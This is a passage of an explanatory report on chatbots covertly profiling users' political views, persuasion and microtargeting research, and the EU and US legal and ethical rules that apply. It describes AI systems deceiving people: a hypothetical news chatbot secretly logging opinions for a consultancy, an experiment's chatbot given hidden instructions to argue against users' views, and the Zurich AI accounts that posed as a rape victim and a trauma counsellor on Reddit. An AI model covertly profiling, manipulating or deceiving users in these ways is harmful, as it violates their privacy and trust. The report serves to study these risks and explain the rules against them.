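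Assistants that declined to give a number may still have been able to estimate one. Users were also asking about themselves, so the refusal rates may not apply when a deployer asks for the same estimate where the user can't see the request.

None of these tests combined all the steps the *Courier* would need. In each, the people had written freely, answered an open survey or followed a script. A much more informative test of the whole method would have a chatbot choose harmless-looking questions, put them to people who had not come to talk about politics, and then compare its guesses with their votes.

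### Who gets misclassified

A test with only two possible answers leaves out many of the people a real profiler would meet. Lee and colleagues had their models choose a party every time, and the study labelled nobody as an independent or non-voter. Suppose 1,000 residents include 350 supporters of each party and 300 people who support neither. A model that correctly labels 72% of the partisans gets 504 people right. It mislabels the other 196 partisans and all 300 of the remaining residents, so only about half of its labels are right. Letting the model answer "neither" or "don't know" would help, but somebody would then have to test how well it recognises such people.

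Other errors come from treating individuals as typical of their group. A profiler that relies on stereotypes will be wrong about people who don't fit them, such as a churchgoing socialist or a vegetarian who wants lower taxes. A longer conversation doesn't correct these mistakes, because more facts about the churchgoer's religion only strengthen the wrong guess.

Even the carefully developed questions about children have this problem. In a 2014 study, Efrén Pérez and Marc Hetherington found that the answers don't measure the same thing among Black and white Americans. Black Americans choose obedience and respect for elders relatively often, yet most vote Democratic. A profiler who used the pattern found among white voters would misjudge many Black voters.

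Knowing more about a person can make some predictions worse. Xu and colleagues adjusted a model to each person's inferred values, which improved its overall accuracy on the survey about medicine, science and risk. But accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points where the person held the majority view, because the adjustment sometimes moved the model away from an ordinary answer that had been right.

Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, where two parties dominate and many tastes have become partisan. Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other languages and political systems. In a country with six parties, each has a lower prior probability, and several may appeal to people with similar habits. A model trained mainly on American text may also apply American associations where they don't hold, for instance by treating regular churchgoing as a sign of support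 for the right in a country with a strong Christian left.

Even a correct guess about someone's party may be a poor guide to their opinions on particular issues, which are what the *Courier*'s deployer asked for. Suppose the consultancy is 80% sure that the resident supports the Greens rather than the Alliance, and that 70% of Green supporters but only 30% of Alliance supporters want more immigration. The probability that she wants more is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. Each further inference brings the estimate closer to the average for all residents.

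The damage is greatest when a database stores the guess as a fact. An entry such as "62% likely to want more immigration, based on a remark about the pool" is defensible. The label "pro-immigration" is easier to sort by, but later readers can't tell that the person never mentioned immigration. Data protection law may still treat the guess much like a stated opinion.

Software can also inflate a stored guess by counting the same remarks twice. If the consultancy records that the resident is 80% likely to be a Green supporter, and its software later uses that figure as the starting point for rereading the same conversation, the estimated odds will rise from 3.9 to 1 to about 15 to 1, or 94%, although she has said nothing new.

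The chatbot's replies may add to the problem. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers put remarks by invented people into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, without stating anyone's politics. ChatGPT inferred their views, and its later answers matched those views in reasoning and vocabulary. If the *Courier*'s chatbot began talking to the resident as though she were a Green supporter, she might go along with it out of politeness, and the software could then log her agreement as further evidence of Green views. People went along in this way when Barari and colleagues' chatbot misclassified their opinions.

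## What can be done with the profiles, and how well does it work?

A campaign or government could use political profiles to find the issues that divide a population, test messages, tailor persuasion to individuals, or pick out critics and possible recruits. In most experiments, tailored messages were little more persuasive than a good message written for everyone, although tailoring has caused the most alarm. Picking people out requires the least information, because one frank remark from a named person may be enough.

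### Finding the issues that divide people

Profiles can show what a whole population thinks even if some of them are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. A harder problem is selection bias, which arises when the people in the data differ from the population being studied.

Suppose 80% of the *Courier*'s users are young, and 70% of the young users but only 40% of the older ones support a new bypass. The raw figure is:

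0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

If the valley has equal numbers of young and old people, and users think like other residents of their age, the true figure is:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

The consultancy would see a comfortable majority where residents are almost evenly split, and might overlook the kind of issue it was looking for. More conversations would not correct the error, because a million users with the same mix of ages would still give 64%.

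Pollsters correct for this by reweighting. The consultancy would count each young user as 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 of a person and each older user as 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 people, which brings the estimate to 55%. Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, so 1,000 users weighted this way give about the same precision as a random sample of 640.

Reweighting fails when users differ from non-users of the same age. If only 55% of all young residents support the bypass, true support is 47.5%, and the reweighted figure of 55% wrongly indicates majority support. The consultancy could not detect this error from its own data, because it has no answers from people who never open the chatbot.

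Chatbot samples can be badly skewed. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users for a chatbot they had built, and 3,160 people took part in the experiment. Republicans made up 31% of registered voters in those states but only 16% of participants. In Florida, where the voter file records race, the Black share fell from 12% of registered voters to 6% of participants. The researchers could measure these gaps because the files list every registered voter. A deployer without such a file would have to guess its users' ages and parties from their conversations, and any errors would carry over into the weights used to correct the sample.

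Most conversations also contain no political opinion. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from three public collections and warned against treating them as ready-made data on attitudes. In the largest collection, politics came up in 3.3% of conversations, and users stated a view in 8.2% of those, or about 27 in every 10,000 conversations overall. After the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election, Americans' political conversations became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme, with no similar shift elsewhere. A profiler comparing the weeks before and after the call could mistake a change in who was voicing opinions for a change in Americans' beliefs.

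A chatbot that asks questions would collect more opinions than these users volunteered. An open poll would still usually give better totals, because pollsters can choose whom to invite and ask everyone the same questions. But operators who only want to inflame people can tolerate large errors in the totals.

### Testing messages

A message test shows different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and compares their opinions afterwards. It doesn't require individual profiles, though a chatbot with many users provides a steady supply of people to test on.

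Campaigns already test advertisements openly. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents, and the analysis used the complete archive, including the failures. Common theories about persuasive advertising were poor guides to which advertisements would work, so testing is valuable, especially to campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely.

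The *Courier* would find it hard to run a good test because it sees replies and clicks, but not whether opinions or votes changed. In MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023), MIT professor David Rand said that a company selling products through Facebook can learn who bought them and adjust its advertisements, but campaigns rarely get reliable information about how people voted.

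Conversation logs become much more useful when combined with measurements of the participants' opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's mind. The persuading chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made freely downloadable models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average, but commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. The training depended on asking people for their opinions before and after the conversation, which the *Courier* could not do without revealing its interest in those opinions.

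### Tailoring persuasion to individuals

Microtargeting means choosing or writing messages for narrow groups or individuals using data about them. The best evidence in its favour comes from the study MIT News described, by Ben Tappin and colleagues. They first tested many video advertisements about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 Americans to learn which advertisements worked on whom. They then showed over 5,000 other people the best advertisement overall, a random one, or one chosen to suit them. Choosing by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing, and the advantage of targeting varied considerably between the two policies.

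In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words for individual participants, using up to nine of their traits. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than an untailored one, and each extra trait made no clear difference.

A widely cited experiment seemed to contradict this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and similar details. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher with GPT-4 that had these details than with human opponents. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them.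 In September 2026, the researchers withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because they had miscalculated the comparison. The estimated advantage from having the details is still large, but with only 150 debates in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to very large.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were much bigger, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Giving a model personal data, including the participant's initial opinion and their own written reasons for it, made it 0.43 points more persuasive. No method of using such data added more than one point, even though the data were close to the best profile the *Courier* could hope to collect. By comparison, a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible had a total effect of about 8 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points,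 but also made their claims less accurate.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found effects of 2.5 to 4 points but no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. In contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small but consistent benefit from matching political advertisements to people's personalities.

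| Study | Compared the tailored message with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Best advertisement for everyone | Up to 70% more effective |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Best untailored message | 4.83 points against 6.20, no clear difference |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | GPT-4 without personal details | Odds 49% higher, not statistically significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Same method without personal data | 0.43 points more persuasive |
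| Argyle and colleagues | Single generic message | No clear difference |
| Simchon and colleagues | Advertisements that fit the person less well | About 2,490 more people per 100,000 rate the advertisement as persuasive |

Much of the disagreement comes from what tailored messages are compared with (the middle column). Hackenburg and Margetts also showed some people messages written for someone with different traits. On support for NATO, the untailored message moved opinion by 8.37 points, correctly tailored messages by 5.62 and wrongly tailored ones by 0.96. A campaign would have done best to send everyone the untailored message, but comparing only the two tailored groups makes tailoring look very powerful.

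The studies also measured different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement, and such ratings are easier to change than opinions about policy. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Matz and colleagues, reported benefits from matching messages to psychological traits. It also relied partly on such ratings, although some of its tests asked about donations or willingness to pay.

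Tappin and colleagues also had better information than GPT-4. They chose among finished advertisements using the measured reactions of thousands of people, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to, say, an older Republican woman. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its predictions may have been wrong or relied on stereotypes, or that the best argument may be the same for most people. In a conversation, a stored profile probably adds even less, because the person types their objections directly to the model.

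These results don't rule out an advantage from tailoring. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts expected later experiments to find some advantage. The newest models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and stronger ones might make better use of a profile. But a profile is also less necessary for stronger models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now persuade better than experts, including world-champion debaters. Where tailoring does help, warning people about it may not cancel the benefit, as Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025).

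A profile might instead help by making a chatbot feel familiar, so that people keep using it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day trial with 992 people who sought relationship advice. They found that repeated use did more than personal data to change how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they thought it was, but personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice.

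### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Nearly all these results come from people who had agreed to read or talk about a political subject. The University of Oxford (2025) noted, when announcing the published version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper, that real-world effects may depend on whether people are willing to have long, demanding conversations about politics. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users choose the subjects themselves.

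Their chatbot worked like a commercial assistant, with web search, file uploads and voice, and ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks, from August to late September 2026, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The 1,422 people in the stealth group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do this only when the subject fitted, and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. The researchers chose basic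 income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up when people ask about work or money.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), about a tenth as much as one overt conversation, which moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

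The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economic news story and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Rarity does not explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. A typical mention was also short, with about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in an overt conversation.

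People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They had still used it about as much as everyone else. Participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive content, which could have put them on guard. A less restrained instruction, or a model trained specifically to persuade, might have changed more minds but would also have been easier to notice.

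### What the shortage of openings means for covert questions

The available data on ordinary use also suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots.

| Conversations | Politics, broadly defined | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, public ChatGPT services, 2023–2025 | 3.3% | – |
| LMSYS-Chat, a site for comparing models, 2023 | 3.9% | – |
| ShareChat, conversations that users made public, 2023–2025 | 18.7% | – |
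| Claude, US users, last week of September 2026 | 5.75% | 0.51% |
| Claude, US users, Election Day 2026 | About 10% | Over 5% |

The first three rows come from Zu, the fourth from Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite, and the last from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The definitions differ, and Zu's includes requests for help with government services. Claude's users may also be unusual, since Epoch AI estimated that only about 4% of American adults used it in a given week. Far more people use chatbots in general. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used them.

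Nobody has repeated Velez and colleagues' experiment with hidden questions, so what it implies for the *Courier* is an inference. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, and immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform. If those conversations were spread randomly among users, the share who gave the chatbot at least one natural chance to ask about immigration would be:

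1 − 0.997⁶⁵ ≈ 18%

Even this figure is probably too high, because some people talk about politics much more than others. The same calculation for basic income, which came up in 3.4% of conversations, predicts that 89% of the group would encounter it, but only 60% did. So after eight weeks of fairly heavy use, a general-purpose chatbot that waited for a natural opening would have collected nothing about immigration from more than four in five users.

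Questions have some advantages over arguments, however. A single answer is enough to start a profile, whereas a single argument rarely changes anyone's mind. Answers about buses or swimming pools can also be weak evidence of someone's politics, even when the conversation offers no natural chance to bring politics up. And a deployer can create such chances, as the researchers did with their news stories and the *Courier* could do with its headlines.

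Elections would also make it easier to elicit opinions covertly. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters using chatbots to research their ballots. Most people wanted information, but Anthropic found that in less prominent contests, such as elections for judges, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding. A voter who asks for that help has a good reason to explain what she cares about, and a follow-up question would seem natural.

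The openings would still come mostly from people a campaign would struggle to persuade. Velez and colleagues point out that those who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. The *Courier*'s fullest profiles would be of people who had already made up their minds, while its profiles of undecided residents would be mostly blank.

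### Picking out critics and recruits

Finding particular people does not require a representative sample or a persuasive message. Political parties do a mild version of this when they look for supporters. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 political parties, that combined poll results with municipal and other data to work out where current and potential supporters lived. Influence operations have also kept lists of useful contacts, as the Internet Research Agency allegedly did.

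The people sought are usually rare, which makes it difficult to identify them accurately. In an invented example, 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are committed critics of the government, and its software flags 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It flags 80 critics and 495 other people, so only 14% of the flags are right. A recruiter can tolerate that, because a wrong flag wastes only one message. A police force might also find the list useful, since it narrows 10,000 people to 575, but most of the people it then investigated would not be committed critics.

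Direct statements are much more reliable than guesses, and people may make them where doing so is most dangerous. In Zu's data, politics came up in 4.0% of conversations in authoritarian countries and 3.1% in democratic ones. People may be turning to chatbots for information that their governments censor, but the difference could also arise because different kinds of people use chatbots in the two groups of countries. If censorship is the reason, a covert chatbot would attract many of the people a government wants to find.

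### Harms that do not depend on persuasion

A dissident whom a chatbot exposes may lose a job or go to prison even if the profiles never change anyone's opinion. People wrongly flagged as dissidents face the same danger, and they can't defend themselves against an inference they have never seen. If users suspect that a chatbot is logging their opinions, many will stop asking it sensitive questions. In a heavily censored country, they could lose one of their few ways to get answers.

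People also lose privacy before anyone uses the profile. The *Courier*'s resident never chose to tell a consultancy about her politics, and she can't ask it to correct or delete a record she doesn't know exists. The record can outlast the campaign that paid for it, and a later owner may use it for something else. If her employer bought it, she could be harmed even if microtargeting adds less than a point of persuasion, as evidence suggests.

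Covert questioning could also damage honest research, which was AAPOR's objection to fundraising disguised as surveys. No study here measured how discovering a covert chatbot affects survey participation, but a related experiment gives some reason for concern. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested ChatGPT's corrections of Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party made the corrections 28% less effective. It also reduced people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it.

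If a covert operation were exposed, people might also become wary of the AI interviewers that universities use openly. If those who already distrust institutions are the first to refuse interviews, honest surveys will miss their opinions, and reweighting by age or party will not correct for this.

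## What do the law and research ethics require people to be told?

European Union law requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI, and generally requires an organisation to get their explicit consent before recording their political opinions. The United States has no general federal law that requires either, and state laws cover only some chatbots and some companies. Rules on disclosing who is paying are the weakest in both places. Professional codes for pollsters forbid disguised research, but they bind only those who agree to follow them.

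### Identity: saying that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed several of the Act's dates, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that this duty began in August as planned. The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. The *Courier*'s owner would probably count as a provider.

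Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), providers must clearly notify people that they are dealing with an AI by the first exchange at the latest, and the system must also disclose this whenever someone asks. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or including a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. The duty covers bots on social networks, including those that start the conversation, so a persona account run entirely by a model would break it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

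The duty has exceptions. Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI when that is already obvious, and the law can authorise undisclosed systems for investigating crimes. The guidelines also exclude replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent. The operators who had ChatGPT write emails for a fake consultancy would therefore not have to disclose its use, even though almost everything else they told recipients was false.

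California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law might not cover a persona account that only asks questions, because its operator could argue that the purpose was to learn how people vote, not to influence their votes.

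Newer state laws cover other kinds of chatbot. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must also remind users they know are minors at least every three hours. New York also requires companion chatbots to be identified as AI. Maine's 2025 law applies to chatbots used in trade, and Utah requires many businesses to disclose their use of AI when a customer clearly asks. A local news chatbot that discusses bin collections doesn't clearly fit most of these categories.

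### Purpose: saying what the answers are for

People learn little from the AI Act's notices about why a system is collecting information. Article 50 does not require an organisation to explain its purpose, even when it uses AI to read people's emotions, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

In the EU, the main law on what people must be told about the use of their data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It binds organisations that decide how and why to use personal data, which it calls controllers. When a controller collects data from someone, it must tell them who it is, what it will use the data for, and which recipients, or kinds of recipient, will get the data. A notice saying that conversations "help improve our service" would not meet this requirement if the real purpose was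 political profiling.

Political opinions are one of the GDPR's "special categories" of data, along with health and religion. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals them unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to a chatbot is explicit consent. Another covers political organisations' data about their own members and regular contacts, and another covers opinions that people have clearly made public themselves, which does not include remarks typed into a private chat window.

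These rules also apply when a controller infers a sensitive fact instead of asking for it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that the special categories include information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Lithuania's ethics commission had published officials' declarations of interests, and the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a record that someone takes the bus and grows vegetables could become special-category data once a profiler uses it to estimate which political party they support.

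The case closest to the *Courier* involves Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, which used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity for political parties from social and demographic data. One man, who had not consented, was upset to learn that it had linked him with a particular party, and sued for €1,000. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that people seeking compensation for a breach of the GDPR must prove that it harmed them, but that the harm need not be serious. The *Courier*'s users could bring a similar claim if they discovered the profiles.

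The AI Act also bans some uses of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, and the July 2026 changes left it in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says it can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. But the technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", according to the law firm Wiggin. The *Courier* deceives its users and gets them to say things they might have kept to themselves, but it would be hard to describe a better-chosen leaflet as significant harm. A chatbot that exposed dissidents to the police would be a much clearer case.

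American law has no equivalent of Article 9. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by leaving out important facts, and it used this power against Cambridge Analytica. But it generally has to find the deception and then prove it, and it has little authority over non-profit organisations. Other federal privacy laws protect particular kinds of data, such as medical records, or particular people, such as young children, but none gives adults a general right to know that a website is recording their political views.

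About 20 states have passed general privacy laws. California's, among the strictest, counts inferences about someone's attitudes as personal information and requires businesses to say what they collect and why. It does not list political opinions among the "sensitive" data that get extra protection, and it exempts non-profits and most small companies. The *Courier* might still be covered, because the law applies to businesses of any size that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, and the consultancy's payments could count as such revenue.

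The professional codes are simpler. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June, forbids members to misrepresent the purpose of research or to present campaigning as research. The international ICC/ESOMAR code (2025) requires market and opinion researchers to explain the general purpose of their research at the beginning or, if the method makes that impossible, at the earliest opportunity.

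ICC/ESOMAR also separates research from "non-research activity", which means using data about individuals to change their opinions or behaviour. Researchers must tell people about this activity before collecting data and get separate consent for it. Sending the resident a leaflet chosen from her answers is non-research activity, so even a properly run survey would need her consent before passing her answers to a campaign for that purpose.

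The two codes differ on AI interviewers. ICC/ESOMAR requires researchers to tell people at the start if a "synthetic persona" is collecting the data, but it defines the term as a digital imitation of a person, which may not cover a plain chatbot. AAPOR's new rules mostly concern what researchers publish afterwards, including the tasks the AI performed, how humans checked its work and any instructions given to chatbots. AAPOR does not explicitly require a notice at the start of an AI interview, though its members must answer participants' questions truthfully and avoid misleading them unnecessarily. AAPOR (2026) plans to review the code more often than every five years because AI is changing so quickly.

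### Sponsor: saying who is paying

Pollsters have a good reason to withhold a sponsor's name, because disclosing it can bias the results. Suppose half the people who answer the phone support the candidate paying for the poll. If the caller starts by naming the sponsor, and 60% of supporters but only 40% of the others stay on the line, the poll will show 60% support for the candidate. Some who stay may also answer more favorably out of politeness.

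AAPOR's code lets researchers withhold information that could bias the answers. If a respondent asks who the sponsor is, the caller can reply that some information can't be revealed, but must not name a false sponsor. A pollster can name the sponsor after the last question, when the name can no longer affect the answers. However, the code requires this disclosure only when results are released, and a campaign may keep the results of a private poll to itself, so some respondents never learn who paid.

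This argument is weaker when a deployer hides the survey itself, even though people may also change their answers when they know they are being surveyed. Hiding the survey removes the choice that a poll respondent has to hang up if the missing name bothers her.

Laws on push polls deal with a related deception. New Hampshire requires people who make push-poll calls to name the candidate they support or oppose. Its definition covers telephone calls that give information about opposing candidates while sounding like an independent survey. A website that asks about a swimming pool and doesn't mention a candidate meets no part of this definition.

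Most other sponsorship rules cover political messages but not the questions asked beforehand. American political committees must put a "paid for by" notice on their mass mailings in federal elections, and political advertisements in the EU must name their sponsor. The resident could see the name of the consultancy's client on the leaflet without ever learning that the client had paid for her conversation about the pool.

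The GDPR can sometimes close this gap. If the consultancy helped decide what the chatbot would collect and why, it would probably be a joint controller with the *Courier*, and users would have to be told its name. Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, should also disclose whom they act for. But the *Courier*'s chatbot could truthfully answer that it acts for the *Courier* without revealing the consultancy's role.

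### Limits on using the profile

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, restricts what happens after the conversation. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must meet three conditions:

- They collected the data from the person directly.
- The person gave explicit consent for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
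- The targeting involves no profiling with special-category data, such as political opinions.

The third condition applies even if the person consents. It also covers opinions inferred from ordinary data, even if the inference is wrong, and relabelling a "Green supporter" as an "active commuter" would not avoid it. People who refuse consent must be able to use the service without political advertising. Anyone who sees a targeted advertisement must be able to find out which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data were used and whether AI was used.

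These conditions apply only online, so they don't cover the consultancy's printed leaflet, although the GDPR still governs the data used to choose it. Parties and other non-profit bodies are also exempt when they write to their own members, former members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to select who gets which message.

### Deception in research and the Zurich experiment

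The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies the deception and no workable method would avoid it. It also forbids deceiving them about research that could be expected to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can (called debriefing) and let participants withdraw their data. US federal rules, which bind most federally funded research, let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the study carries minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver.

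Zhan and colleagues' experiment on chatbots that sought personal information fits this pattern, because its participants had agreed to be in a study and were debriefed. The people in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment had not agreed to take part.

The Zurich accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers did not tell users that an AI had written the comments, that the comments were part of an experiment, or that a university was behind them. Some users also did not know that the researchers had tailored replies to their politics and other traits, which were inferred from their old posts.

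The forum's moderators wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that their rules banned undisclosed AI comments and that they would have refused permission if asked. The researchers contacted them only afterwards, as a disclosure step in the study that the university's ethics board had approved. The board had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

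The researchers defended the study by saying that revealing the AI would have made it unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. Retraction Watch reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

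The researchers were partly right that they needed to hide the AI. A downloaded copy of the forum can't show whether users would notice an AI among them, and disclosure would have made that impossible to test. The finding that nobody noticed is one of the study's most useful results. But the test didn't justify inventing a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, or estimating anyone's politics, because it could have been done without them. Checking each comment also did little to protect users whose circumstances the researchers did not know.

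The debriefing was weak too. The moderators, not the researchers, announced the experiment to the forum, about a month after learning of it. Only people who came back to the forum would see the announcement, so someone who had discussed a painful subject with an account posing as a survivor might never find out.

The university's ethics commission first formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter checks, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that it had no power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the moderators went public, the university announced a further investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit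 banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

An experiment like the Zurich one might not break the AI Act's disclosure rule if it were run in the EU today. The rule excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Another possible reason is that a human reviewed every comment in the Zurich experiment. Data protection law and research ethics would still apply, and the estimates of political orientation would be special-category data. The research exclusion would not cover the *Courier*, whose purpose is commercial and political.

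### Would the *Courier* be breaking the rules?

The answer depends mostly on where its users live.

| Rule | Whom it binds | In force since | Would the *Courier* break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | May 2018 | Yes, it has no explicit consent and hides its purpose |
| AI Act, duty to disclose an AI | Providers of systems that talk to people | August 2026 | No, the chatbot has a clear label |
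| AI Act, manipulation ban | Those who supply or use AI systems | February 2025 | Probably not, without significant harm |
| EU political advertising rules on targeting | Those who use personal data to target online advertisements | October 2025 | Not with a printed leaflet, but yes with an online version |
| California's bot law | People who use bots to sell or to influence votes | July 2019 | No, the chatbot has a clear label |
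| US ban on deceptive business practices | Most companies | 1938 | Probably, if its privacy notice misleads users |
| New Hampshire's push-poll law | People who make push-poll calls | Before 2019 | No, it makes no calls |
| AAPOR and ICC/ESOMAR codes | Members and others who adopt them | Current versions 2026 and 2025 | Yes, if they bind the consultancy |

To comply with the GDPR, the *Courier* would have to tell users before its first question that it records their political opinions for a consultancy, and get their explicit consent. It would then no longer be collecting opinions covertly, and it would probably collect much less, as Zhan and colleagues' optional form did.

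These rules also depend on somebody noticing a violation. Under the GDPR, the resident could demand a copy of her data, including the estimate of her politics, but she would first have to suspect that the data existed. An owner willing to hide the log might also lie about it. Fines are even less likely to deter a foreign influence operation.

### Companies that use chats under their published terms

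Some large companies openly use chatbot conversations to choose advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The change did not initially apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and matched them to the subject of the conversation.

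The companies argue that this is ordinary personalisation, that it pays for free services, and that users can read about it in advance. Meta compared it to using people's likes and follows, said it would notify users before the change, and promised not to choose advertisements based on conversations about politics, religion, health and several other sensitive subjects. OpenAI said that advertisers would not see conversations, that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near political subjects, and that users could turn off personalisation.

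Critics reply that people tell a chatbot things they would never reveal by liking a page, and that few people read the terms. A coalition of privacy and consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to block Meta's plan, which gave Meta AI users no way to opt out entirely. Even where people can opt out, the option may make little difference, since few of the chatbot users Malki and colleagues surveyed had opted out of model training.

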